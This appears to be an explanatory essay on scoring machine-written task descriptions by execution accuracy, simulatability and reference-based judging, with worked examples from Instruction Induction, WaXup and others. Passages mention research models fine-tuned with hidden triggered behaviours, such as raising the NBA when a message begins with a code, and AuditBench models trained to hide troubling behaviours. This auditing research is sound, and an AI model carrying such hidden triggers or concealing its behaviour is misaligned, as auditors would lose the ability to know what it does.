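# Execution accuracy and simulatability as scores for machine-written task descriptions

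## How a task description is scored by following it

A task description states, in ordinary language, what output belongs to each input. For example, "Give the plural of the word" assigns "cats" to "cat" and "lives" to "life". Language models can write such descriptions, and a researcher may want one to find out what a set of examples has in common or what a trained model has learned to do. A fluent description can be wrong, so reading it is a poor way to judge it. The researcher can instead give the description to someone who has seen nothing else, have them follow it on new inputs, and count how often they produce the right output.

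*Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) introduced this way of scoring instructions that a model has inferred from examples. In one task, a language model was shown five pairs of sentences. One pair changed "As soon as you can" to "At your earliest convenience", and another changed "Sorry I messed up" to "I apologise for my wrongdoings". The prompt said that a friend had received an instruction and five inputs and had written an output for each. It ended with "The instruction was", which the model completed with "translate the inputs into more formal language".

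To score that instruction, the researchers gave it to a model without the story or the five pairs, along with a new informal sentence. The model wrote a formal version, and a simple program compared it with the researchers' own formal version. They repeated this for a set of informal sentences and averaged the scores.

The *describer* is the model or method that writes the description, and the *executor* is the model or person who follows it on the *test inputs*. Here both were InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The *target outputs* are what the executor should produce, and a *matching function* measures how close it came. The formality task has no *described model*, because the researchers wanted to describe a task rather than a model's behavior. When the aim is to state what a trained model does, that model is the described model, and its outputs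 can serve as the targets. The describer and the described model are sometimes the same. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model to state in two or three sentences how it handles a type of request, such as requests that elicit hate speech, and then checks the statement against what the same model does with such requests.

### The score and its parts

Written out, the score of a description is

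S(d) = (1/n) Σₓ match(E(d, x), y)

Here d is the description, x is a test input, and y is the target output for x. E(d, x) is the output that the executor E produces from d and x. The matching function compares E(d, x) with y and returns 1 for a match, 0 for a miss, or a fraction in between. S(d) is the average of these values over all n test inputs. If an executor follows "give the plural of the word" on 100 nouns and gets 87 right, S(d) is 0.87.

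The choice of matching function matters, and Honovich and colleagues varied it by task. Where they could, they required the executor's first sentence, in lower case, to equal the target exactly. For picking the animals out of a list, they compared sets, since order doesn't matter. For rhymes, they accepted any word from the right rhyming group. Making a sentence more formal has no single right answer, so for that task they measured word overlap with F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences.

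In the paper's sample pair for the formality task, "Please call once you get there" becomes "Please call upon your arrival". An executor that writes "Kindly telephone upon your arrival" shares three words with the target, and both sentences have five words, so the match is (2 × 3)/(5 + 5), or 0.6. An executor that writes "Please telephone when you arrive" shares only "please" and gets 0.2. One that copies the input gets 4/11, about 0.36, because "please" and "call" are also in the target. On this input, copying therefore scores higher than a respectable formal sentence. Averaging over many inputs reduces the effect of such accidents but doesn't remove it, and a score of 0.5 on formality doesn't mean the same thing as 0.5 on plurals.

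The notation S(d) is a little misleading because it lists the description as the only thing the score depends on. The same description can get a different score if the executor, the matching function, the test inputs or the source of the targets changes.

For instruction induction, the researchers assembled 24 tasks, ranging from extracting the first letter of a word, through plurals, antonyms and translation, to judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They split each task's input-output pairs into an *induce* set, for writing instructions, and an *execute* set, for testing them. Each prompt contained five pairs (the *demonstrations*) drawn at random from the induce set, and the researchers made 100 prompts per task, each of which yielded one instruction. The execute set normally held 100 inputs, but formality is one of the exceptions. The researchers wrote only 30 pairs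 for it in all, so its test set is much smaller. The reported figure for a task is the average of S(d) over all 100 instructions, so it grades the describer rather than any one description, and a describer with a middling average may have written some excellent descriptions and some useless ones.

*Execution accuracy* is the share of held-out inputs on which an executor, given only the description and the input, produces the target output. Not every later system limits the executor to these two things. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) uses a dedicated model, the Inferer, to apply written rules much as an interpreter runs code, but it also gives the Inferer solved examples. Models can often do a task from solved examples alone, so the examples may account for some of the Inferer's accuracy. As a safeguard, the procedure withholds the outputs of two examples, requires the Inferer to get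 both exactly right, and then repeats the check with two others. Passing is decent evidence that the Inferer has found the pattern, though it could have done so from the remaining examples rather than the rule.

### Simulatability

Interpretability research, the study of how to make trained models understandable to people, developed much the same procedure under the name *simulatability*. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used the term for a property of the model itself. A model is simulatable in this sense if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A short list of rules would meet this standard, but a large neural network would not, nor, as Lipton pointed out, would a sufficiently unwieldy list of rules.

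Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed experiments in which a person uses an explanation in place of the model's parameters. In *forward simulation*, the person is given an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, regardless of the true answer. In *counterfactual simulation*, as they defined it, the person is given an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say how to change the input to produce a different, desired output.

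Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both the forward and the counterfactual test on people. They changed the counterfactual test by making the edits themselves, which is easier to scale up than asking people to invent them, and had people predict the model's output on the edited input. In one item, the model had classified the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and people had to predict how it would classify "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model classified that as positive too. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations attached and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again.

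Both senses of counterfactual simulation are still in use. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), users change an attribute until the prediction flips, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the test the way Hase and Bansal ran it. Only Hase and Bansal's version fits the formula above, because it ends with a predicted output that can be compared with an actual output.

Forward simulation fits this form directly, with the explanation as d, the person or model making the prediction as E, and the described model's output on x as y. In the counterfactual test, the predictor also sees an original input and the model's output for it, so d includes these as well as the explanation, and the test inputs are variations on the original. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines *simulation precision* in exactly this form, as an average that counts each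 match as one and each miss as zero. If a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins too, and a no counts against the explanation.

Studies differ in which inputs they count in n. In Chen and colleagues' study, readers could say that an explanation implied nothing about an input, and precision leaves such inputs out of the average. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input so that explanations covering very few cases would gain no advantage.

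Most of these experiments grade an explanation of one particular output. A task description is a claim about all inputs, so the more natural test for it is forward simulation, which means using the description to predict the output for a new input.

Execution accuracy and simulatability differ in what y is and in what the executor is told. In instruction induction, y is the *gold label*, the output that the dataset counts as correct, and the executor is told to carry out the description. In a simulatability test, y is whatever the described model outputs, mistakes included, and the executor, usually called a simulator, is given the description as evidence about that model's behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told participants to predict the answer of "the robot" and not to give the answer they themselves believed was correct.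 Chen and colleagues had people follow the model's explanation wherever it was relevant and use their own knowledge only for what it left out. A description that correctly reports a model's bad habit therefore gains points when y is the model's output but loses them when y is the gold label.

### What a high score is evidence for

Suppose that "translate the inputs into more formal language" scores very well. The most modest conclusion is that the sentence is a useful prompt, meaning that this executor produces the wanted outputs when given the sentence and inputs like these. The score measures this directly, so the only uncertainty is sampling error from a finite n.

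One might also conclude that the description has *behavioural faithfulness*, meaning it correctly states what the described model outputs, including on untested inputs. Much work on explanations uses "faithful" in roughly this way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as the special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is human. On their reading, a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful to it, though no human could predict its behaviour from them.

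A high score implies behavioural faithfulness only if the test inputs represent the untested ones and the executor's outputs come from what the description states. Either assumption can fail. If a model makes every sentence more formal unless it contains a swear word, the description "make the sentence more formal" will match its behaviour on any test set without swearing. The executor can also depart from the description. Honovich and colleagues report that InstructGPT, when instructed to add an "s" to each word, still turned "life" into "lives", so the incorrect instruction received credit.

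*Process faithfulness* is stricter still, because it requires the description to state correctly how the described model arrives at its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reserve the word "faithfulness" for this, and use "fidelity" for the degree to which an explanation reproduces the model's decisions. Addition shows how a description can have fidelity without faithfulness. One of the 24 instruction-induction tasks is to add two numbers between 0 and 99, which allows 10,000 ordered pairs. One model might add digit by digit and carry, while another might store all 10,000 answers in a table. "Add the two numbers" is behaviourally faithful to both. "Add the two numbers digit by digit, carrying where necessary" would score just as well for both, given an executor who can carry, but it correctly describes only the first model's process.

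Inferring a matching process from matching outputs therefore requires an extra premise. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one that underlies many evaluations: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They present this as an assumption that other researchers rely on, and leave its merits for later discussion. The two adding models are a counterexample, at least as long as the inputs stay below 100. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also points out that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so tests of faithfulness use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of the process.

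Some purposes don't require process faithfulness. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that reports "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". If the report is accurate, an auditor can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will let through, without knowing how the network detects the word. An engineer who wants to edit the network to remove this habit, without changing the model's other behaviour, would also need to know how the network detects the word.

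## Comparing the description with a reference text or running it

A researcher who already has a correct description of a task can grade a new one without running it, by measuring how similar the two texts are. The result is a *reference-based score*, and the correct description is the *reference*. This method takes little compute, and a weak executor can't distort the score. However, two descriptions can have very similar wording and still describe different tasks.

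### Similarity to human-written instructions

Honovich and colleagues scored their machine-written instructions both by comparing them with references and by running them. To get references, they showed college graduates the same prompt that the models received and collected ten instructions for each task. They checked these by hand, discarded any that misdescribed the task, and called the rest the *gold* instructions.

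They compared each machine-written instruction with the gold ones using BERTScore, a measure that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues published in 2020. Counting shared words would give "find a rhyme" almost no credit against "write a rhyming word", because only "a" appears in both. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and the words around it. Words with similar meanings in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

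For each word of the new instruction, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision, P. Doing the same for each word of the reference gives the recall, R. The final score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the best matches for "find", "a" and "rhyme" have similarities of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95, so P is 0.90. Going the other way, "write", "a", "rhyming" and "word" might get 0.80, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70, so R is 0.85 and F1 is about 0.87. (I.e., the pair does well despite sharing one word. The similarities are invented for the example.)

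Raw BERTScores tend to be high even for unrelated sentences, so users often rescale them by subtracting b, the average score of unrelated sentence pairs, and dividing by 1 − b. If b were 0.60, a raw score of 0.87 would become about 0.68, and anything below 0.60 would become negative. Honovich and colleagues report a few negative averages, which suggests that they rescaled too, although they don't discuss it. A BERTScore of 44 is therefore not a percentage and isn't comparable with an execution accuracy of 44%.

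Since a correct instruction can be worded in many ways, the researchers compared each machine-written instruction with every gold instruction for its task and kept only the highest score. This is fairer to unusual wordings, but it also makes a vague instruction more likely to score well, because the instruction needs to resemble only one of up to ten gold instructions in form.

For a human comparison, the researchers recruited a control group of annotators who had written none of the gold instructions. They gave this group the same prompts as the models and scored the resulting instructions in the same way. The averages over all 24 tasks, shown below, are now historical, since the models date from 2022 or earlier.

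| Who wrote the instructions | BERTScore | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People (control group) | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| InstructGPT, largest version | 44.4 | 43.6 |
| GPT-3 davinci, the largest original GPT-3 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3 curie, a smaller version | 13.9 | 7.9 |

People rank first on both scores, InstructGPT second and the original GPT-3 models far behind, but the size of the gap depends on the score. GPT-3 davinci reached 24% of the human level on BERTScore but only 10% on execution accuracy. The order of the two GPT-3 models also differs between the scores, though the differences there are too small to mean much.

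Part of davinci's higher relative standing on BERTScore comes from uninformative instructions. One of its more common answers was "Write an output for every input", which is useless as an instruction because it is true of all 24 tasks. The benchmark's wording for the rhyming task, "Write a word that rhymes with the input word", is also a short command that begins with "write" and mentions an input. By the word-overlap F1 used for the formality task, the uninformative instruction scores (2 × 2)/(6 + 9), or 0.27, against this reference. A usable instruction such as "Find something ending in the same sound" shares only "the" with the reference and scores 2/(7 + 9), or 0.13.

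BERTScore should narrow that gap, because "sound" and "rhymes" have related meanings, but it still gives a description a higher score for being worded like an instruction. Honovich and colleagues report that the empty instructions' overlap with the references inflates their BERTScore. Execution accuracy mostly avoids the problem, because nothing in "Write an output for every input" would lead an executor given the word "sing" to write "ring". GPT-3's instructions scored below 10% on 20 of the 24 tasks.

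Execution accuracy needs a reference score because an executor can fail even when the instruction is correct. The researchers therefore ran the gold instructions through the same executor and treated the result as an approximate ceiling. On some tasks the control group's instructions scored higher, even though the researchers had verified the gold instructions and had not filtered the control group's. They attributed this to variance in the executor.

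The word "ceiling" is misleading, because the figure is an average over several correct instructions, and some of them must score above it unless they all tie. If the gold instructions for a task range from 50 to 80 and average 65, a few control instructions whose wording happens to suit the executor could easily average 70. A small gap between a description's score and the ceiling, in either direction, is therefore weak evidence about whether the description is correct.

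### Using a language model as the judge

Two more recent projects have a language model read both texts and grade their similarity from 1 to 5. Both projects try to describe what a model has learned from *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower dataset.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of models, each with a different hidden behavior. One model brought up the NBA whenever a message began with a certain code and otherwise answered normally. Using a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning, the researchers then trained an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, so that a fine-tuned model with the adapter attached would answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They trained the adapter on 4,660 fine-tuned models and tested it on 100 others with new topics.

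OpenAI's o4-mini scored each answer by comparing it with the true topic. "Artistic Expression" scored 4 when the topic was "Art Exhibitions", and "Jazz Education" scored 3 when it was "Jazz Documentaries". Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, averaged 4.82 with the adapter and 1.12 when asked the question without it.

These are impressive results for naming a topic, but as a task description, "refers to the NBA" leaves out when the model does so. The topic score doesn't penalize this omission because the reference is only the name of the topic. An executor that followed "refer to the NBA" on ordinary messages would disagree with the described model nearly every time. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test models right, and the result was the same for all five base models they tried.

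The grades are also somewhat arbitrary in the middle of the scale. A second experiment used models fine-tuned on news stories and had the adapter supply the headline. One true headline was about officials who took money from libraries to pay for road repairs. In the adapter's version, officials delayed the road repairs because the money had gone elsewhere. This reverses the direction of the money, and it earned a 3. The rubric for topics gives "Movies" and "Cinema" as an example of a 4, but "Economic Inequality" and "Wealth Inequality" as an example of a 5. The inequality pair seems further apart to me than the film pair, because two people with equal incomes can have very unequal wealth.

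Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, applied the same approach to descriptions of whole tasks. They introduced a way to get more training examples for the adapter by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models. They used 987 language tasks, including translation, classification and list processing, and asked each model "What task have you been finetuned on?" The reference was the benchmark's description of the task, such as "Translate from Gujarati to Marathi."

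For testing, they split the data for each of 90 tasks in half and fine-tuned a separate model on each half. They put one model from each pair in the adapter's training set, along with the task's description, and held out the other. The test models were therefore new to the adapter, but their reference descriptions were in its training set, so it could score well by recognising the task and recalling the benchmark's wording. That's a useful ability, but it doesn't show how well the adapter would describe a task whose description it hadn't been trained on.

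The judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Its rubric gives a 1 to unrelated tasks, a 2 to tasks in the same field with different goals, a 3 to tasks that share some steps, and a 4 to tasks with the same function but different parameters, such as translating English to French and translating English to Spanish. A 5 requires identical goals and parameters, as with "Translate from EN to FR" and "Convert this English text into French".

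Suppose a model translates English to French but is described as translating English to Spanish, and the judge gives the description 4 out of 5. An executor following that description turns "I don't know" into "No lo sé", where the target is "Je ne sais pas". The executor will fail in the same way on almost every input, except for the occasional name or number that is the same in both languages. The rubric's mathematical example of a 4 is similar. The area of a circle is πr² and its perimeter is 2πr, so someone who calculates one when asked for the other gets the right number only when the radius is 2.

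This makes the average grade hard to interpret. An average of 4 could mean that every description names the wrong language, or that three-quarters are perfect and the rest are nonsense. Execution accuracy would be close to zero in the first case and perhaps 75% in the second.

The same arithmetic applies to the reported results. On models fine-tuned from Gemma 3 1B in the standard setting, the average grade was 4.64 without weight averaging and 4.87 with it. Each description graded below five loses one to four points, so an average loss of 0.36 could mean that anywhere from 9% to 36% of descriptions fell short, and an average loss of 0.13 could mean anywhere from about 3% to 13%. The average grade did improve, but because these ranges overlap, the averages don't show that more of the descriptions became correct. The share of fives would be more informative, since only interchangeable tasks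 get a five under the rubric.

Boëlle and colleagues checked whether the grades depended on the judge. A larger Gemini model gave the same grade to 94.4% of the answers, and human grades matched the original judge's on 96 of 100. Weight averaging also scored better on a separate measure, which compares one vector for each whole description. These results are good evidence that the judge applies the rubric consistently. They don't show whether the rubric measures the right thing, because a careful person using it would also give the Spanish description a 4.

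Model judges have a clear advantage over word-matching when a correct description has unusual wording. "Convert this English text into French" gets full marks however the reference is worded. A description that produces the same outputs by a different method is harder to grade. One of the benchmark's tasks is to find the largest number in each of several lists. "Sort each list in ascending order and give the last number" produces the right answer for every list, so an executor that can sort would score 100%. But under the rubric, the judge has to consider whether the two tasks need the same core transformation, and I can easily imagine a judge deciding that sorting isn't the same as finding a maximum and awarding a 3 or 4.

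The paper also uses a more forgiving test on AuditBench, a collection of models trained to hide troubling behaviours. The judge answers yes or no to whether a description would help an auditor discover the hidden behaviour, and a description that points towards the right area gets a yes. This standard is sensible for an auditor who wants leads to follow up, but a description can meet it without being specific enough to execute.

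### Matching the outputs

Running a description means comparing many outputs instead of comparing two descriptions, but comparing outputs also requires a standard of similarity. An exact match or a set match is enough when each input has only one right answer.

Other tasks have many right answers, and any leniency in scoring them can be exploited. For synonyms, Honovich and colleagues had one target word per input and accepted any output that contained it, even a list, so an executor that writes ten candidates has ten chances to be right. "List many words with a similar meaning" could outscore "write a synonym", although the latter better describes a dataset in which every output is one word.

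Lenient scoring also helps explain some of GPT-3's results. Its instructions came close to human performance on only three tasks: formality, cause selection (choosing which of two sentences describes the cause of the other) and rewriting sentences in the passive voice. The researchers attribute the formality and cause selection results to a lenient metric, which makes sense for formality because even a copied input earns partial credit. In the passive-voice task, an irrelevant instruction happened to prompt the right kind of output.

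It's less clear for cause selection. The paper's appendix lists no special metric for that task, which implies that answers had to match exactly. I think a more likely explanation is that there are only two candidate answers. The test set contains each pair of sentences in both orders, so an executor that always picked the first sentence would be right half the time without any information about the task.

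Strict matching causes the opposite error by marking down accurate descriptions. For the task of rating how similar two sentences are, the researchers accepted a number from 0 to 5, its label (such as "perfectly"), or both together. They quote "Determine whether the two sentences are about the same thing" as an accurate instruction for this task, but an executor that follows it will presumably answer yes or no, neither of which was accepted. They did accept "yes" in place of "same" in the task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A loosely worded description's score can therefore depend on which alternative answers the researchers thought to include.

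*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much models' scores change when a program rewrites the prompt, shows how a correct answer can fail on format. In one arithmetic problem, the right answer was 91 trees. The model ended its reply by stating that Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years, but the scoring program took the last number, 10, and marked the answer wrong. In another case, a model had to return data in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. It returned the JSON but surrounded it with explanation, which caused an error and a score of 0%. With a rewritten prompt that ruled out additional text, it scored 60%.

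The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but the difficulty for scoring descriptions remains. The rewritten arithmetic prompt asked the model to highlight the final answer at the end of its response. This instruction fixed the score but contained no information about arithmetic. If a describer adds a similar instruction to a task description, execution accuracy may rise even though the task is described no better.

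One precaution is to put the formatting requirements in a fixed part of the prompt that accompanies every description, so that the descriptions are scored on what they say about the task. Reading a sample of the failures also helps, because it easily reveals errors that can't be seen in the average score, such as a program wrongly taking 10 as the answer.

### When the two kinds of score disagree

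Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, graded the same descriptions with both scores and got quite different results. The descriptions were of *features*, patterns in a model's internal activity that respond to particular kinds of text. For example, a good description of a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be "city names". Task descriptions can be scored the same way.

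For the reference-based score, a language model judged how similar each description was to an existing label for the feature. For the other score, a simulator used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each word of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Both scores used a scale where 100 is perfect.

The existing labels scored 100 with the judge because they were the references, but only 43.3 with the simulator. One of the trained describers scored 76.0 with the judge and 45.6 with the simulator, so the judge deducted 24 points for departing from labels that were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting the feature. Like the control group beating the gold instructions, this shows that a reference text isn't necessarily the best one to follow.

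The scores also ranked two simpler methods in opposite orders. Copying the label of the most similar feature in the training data got 58.5 from the judge and 33.7 from the simulator. SelfIE, which prompts a model with no special training to describe the feature and keeps the best of five attempts, got 40.1 and 36.4. A plausible reason is that copied labels have the same style as the references, which raises the score from a judge comparing texts but doesn't help predict what the feature does.

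If the two scores disagree, I'd usually trust execution over resemblance to a reference when a small detail changes every output, as the choice of language does in translation. Execution is also often the only option. An auditor who needs a describer for an unfamiliar model has no reliable description to compare against, but if they can run the model, they can use its outputs as targets. Even when a benchmark supplies a reference, it describes the dataset, and the fine-tuned model may have learned something else from that data.

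A reference-based score is better evidence than execution accuracy when there's a complete and trustworthy reference but no executor that can do the task. Given five solved examples, InstructGPT produced the second letter of a word only 34% of the time, although every person in the control group described that task correctly. "Extract the second letter" might well get a poor execution score from such a model, but a comparison with the reference would show that the description was correct. A reference-based score is also better evidence for tasks such as finding what several objects have in common, where good answers vary too much for a simple matching function to recognise them all.

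Reporting both scores takes little extra work when a reference exists, and a disagreement between them narrows down what to check. If a description resembles the reference but fails when an executor follows it, it may have a wrong detail, such as Spanish instead of French, or the problem may be in the executor or the matching function. If it works but doesn't resemble the reference, it may be a correct alternative, such as sorting the lists, or the executor may be getting the right outputs for reasons unrelated to the description.

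## Correct answers or the model's own answers as the target

Which of two descriptions scores higher can depend on whether y is the correct answer or the described model's own output. Only the model's own outputs can test whether a description of the model is accurate.

Suppose a classifier labels product reviews as positive or negative by sentiment, except that it labels a review negative whenever it mentions price. A researcher runs it on 100 reviews, half of them positive, and 10 of the positive ones mention price. The classifier gets those 10 wrong and the other 90 right, since negative is the correct label for any negative review that mentions price.

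Description A is "say whether the review is positive". Description B is "say whether the review is positive, but call it negative if it mentions price". With an executor that follows both perfectly, the scores are:

| Description | Against gold labels | Against the model's outputs | Against the model's outputs, when half the inputs are model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sentiment only) | 100% | 90% | 50% |
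| B (sentiment and price) | 90% | 100% | 100% |

A researcher who wanted to describe the classifier but scored against gold labels would pick A and not learn about the price rule, because B loses ten points for describing the classifier correctly.

Cognitive scientists make the same choice when they model people. In one type of experiment, participants see labelled shapes and work out what a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" means. The meaning might be "blue or small, but not both". Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, judged language models partly by how well they fitted the participants' behaviour, including their mistakes. A program that always found the right meaning would be a poor model of people, because they often get it wrong.

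### Why an accurate model is hard to tell from its task

Let a be the described model's accuracy. An executor that perfectly follows a correct description of the task, such as the task's name, always outputs the gold label. It therefore agrees with the model only when the model is right, and scores a against the model's outputs. A perfect description of the model scores 1, so it can gain at most 1 − a over the task's name.

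A similar limit applies to every description. Switching targets can change the match only on inputs where the targets differ, and by at most one point per input, so

|S_gold(d) − S_model(d)| ≤ 1 − a

In the review example a is 0.9, and both descriptions move by the full ten points.

If a classifier is 99% accurate, "say whether the review is positive" scores 99% against its outputs, however strange its errors are. A random sample of 100 reviews has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no errors, in which case A and B tie. The researcher needs about 300 reviews for a 95% chance of catching at least one error, and a single error is easily lost among the executor's own mistakes. So the better a model is at its task, the weaker a high score is as evidence that the describer knew anything about the model beyond its task.

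### Testing on the model's mistakes

The usual remedy is to include more of the model's errors in the test than random sampling would. Hase and Bansal balanced their test data by whether the model was correct, so that people couldn't succeed just by guessing the true label. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balance their inputs the same way for language-model simulators in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, and recommend oversampling errors.

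Balancing by class is a different precaution, which prevents anyone from scoring well by always naming the more common class. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) had participants predict an AI's decision on 20 trials, with equal numbers from two classes, which put chance at 50%. Someone who can tell which class is correct could still score well, because an accurate model will usually agree with them. The 100 reviews above are balanced by class, and A still gets 90%.

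Collecting errors can take a lot of labelling. Finding k errors from a classifier with accuracy a takes about k/(1 − a) labelled inputs, so finding 50 from a 99% accurate classifier means labelling roughly 5,000 reviews. In the example, the researcher has only 10 errors, so a balanced test would consist of those and 10 reviews that the classifier got right.

Oversampling can also help the wrong description. All 10 errors are positive reviews that the classifier called negative. The description "Say that every review is negative" therefore matches the classifier on all 10, and on 50 of the 90 reviews the classifier got right. In a test that is half errors, its expected score is about 78%, which is 28 points higher than A's, although it scores only 60% on the original 100 reviews and contains nothing about sentiment or price.

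The researcher could choose the other 10 reviews so that the classifier called all of them positive. That would lower the all-negative description's score to 50%, but every review in the test would then be positive, so "call it negative if it mentions price and positive otherwise" would score 100% without mentioning sentiment. It is safer to report the score separately for each combination of gold label and model output. Here there are three: 40 positive reviews that the classifier called positive, 10 positive reviews that it called negative, and 50 negative reviews that it called negative. Only B matches the classifier on every review in all three groups.

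A researcher can also combine the separate scores to get the score on a random sample. If the model's accuracy is a, and a description matches the model on a share r of its correct answers and a share w of its errors, that score is ar + (1 − a)w. For A, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 90%. The average from a test with equal numbers of correct answers and errors shouldn't replace this figure, because it gives errors far more weight than they have in ordinary use.

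A low score on the errors doesn't always count against a description. Some models make scattered mistakes with no common cause, which no short description will predict. "Goes by sentiment, with occasional mistakes" may then be the best summary available. The gold labels can also be wrong, and a test made up largely of cases where the model disagrees with them will include a higher share of mislabelled reviews. Reading through the supposed errors before using them is tedious but worthwhile.

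### When the model's answers vary

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an input may not have a single output to use as the target. A researcher can make the target nearly repeatable by setting the model to pick the most likely word every time, but users may be running the model with the randomness left on.

The alternative is to run the model repeatedly on each input. Suppose the classifier labels a positive review that mentions price negative on 80% of runs and positive on 20%, and is otherwise as before. Two runs on such a review agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. On the other 90 reviews they always agree, so average agreement across all 100 is 96.8%. An executor that imitated the classifier perfectly, including its randomness, would also average 96.8%, so it would be unfair to hold it to a standard of 100%.

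An executor that gives one fixed answer per input can, however, score higher than the model's agreement with itself. Its ceiling is the frequency of the model's most common output, averaged over the inputs. Description B has the executor call all of those 10 reviews negative, which matches 80% of runs on them and gives an overall score of 98%. That is higher than the classifier's agreement with itself. It is also higher than the score of a more accurate description that gives the 80% figure and leads the executor to vary its answers accordingly.

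Comparing whole distributions avoids penalising the more accurate description. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the model's probability for each output and q is the predicted probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The description with the 80% figure has a divergence of zero on the price reviews. B assigns zero probability to an answer that occurs on a fifth of the runs, so its divergence is infinite.

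Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used this measure to test how well models predict their own choices in ethical dilemmas with two options. They averaged each model's probabilities for the options over ten runs in which it reasoned step by step. They then asked it ten times to predict, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose. For comparison, the model also answered each dilemma directly without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its direct answers were, so it wasn't just reporting its first reaction. The test did not require the models to put a rule into words.

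### Stating a rule that the model already follows

If a model applies a known rule almost without error, its outputs nearly match the gold labels, so a correct statement of the rule is also a nearly correct description of the model. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built the ArticulateRules benchmark on this idea in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*. They did most of the work by June 2023, so the results are dated, but the design is still good.

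Each input was a string of five words or digits, and a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'" labelled it true or false. There were 29 types of rule. Before asking a model for the rule, the researchers checked that it could classify ordinary strings and then strings they had altered to mislead it, for instance by misspelling the key word, translating it or inserting a space. The altered strings also helped to clarify the rule. For example, a labelled string containing "DOG" shows whether the rule "contains the word 'dog'" is case-sensitive.

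Even perfect classification wouldn't prove that a model is following the known rule. As the paper points out, the model could be following "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and no one would notice without testing that invented word. The researchers therefore aimed for a close match, around 90% or better on altered strings, and treated the known rule as the right answer.

The original GPT-3 wasn't good enough at classifying, so they fine-tuned it on labelled strings. They kept the 10 rules on which it then classified ordinary strings without error. Then they trained it further on altered strings until its accuracy exceeded 90% on both kinds for all 10 rules. When they asked this model to state the rules, it got none right in 200 attempts. They next fine-tuned it on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this with each rule held out in turn. It still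 scored zero on 7 of the 10. Its best result was 40%, for rules requiring two particular words in alphabetical order.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time when given 64 labelled strings in its prompt, against 7% for GPT-3 and 1% for the smaller Curie. Each model was tested only on the three rule types it classified best, so the tests weren't identical.

### Acting on a rule and stating it

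HERO'S JOURNEY, a suite of text games by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), scores how well a model applies a rule separately from how well it states the rule. In one game, the player must defeat a guardian whose class and role determine which weapon will work. The player reads accounts of earlier warriors, works out the pattern and then faces a new combination of class and role. If defeating a ranger requires a colossal weapon and defeating a berserker requires a grey one, the player should buy a colossal grey weapon for a guardian who is both. Four of the eight tasks are about choosing weapons, and the other four are about extra steps, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

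The score for acting is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency factor, (n/t − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of options and t is the attempt that succeeded. With four options, the factor is 1 for success on the first attempt, 0.33 on the second, 0.11 on the third and 0 on the fourth. For the stating score, the model describes the rule in its own words, and a language model grades the description against the true rule. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

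| Player and task | Acting | Stating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini: class sets the weapon's size, role sets its colour | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash: class sets the weapon's size, but one role overrides it | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B: class sets an extra step, role sets when to take it | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| People: class sets the weapon's size, but one role overrides it | 0.78 | 1.00 |

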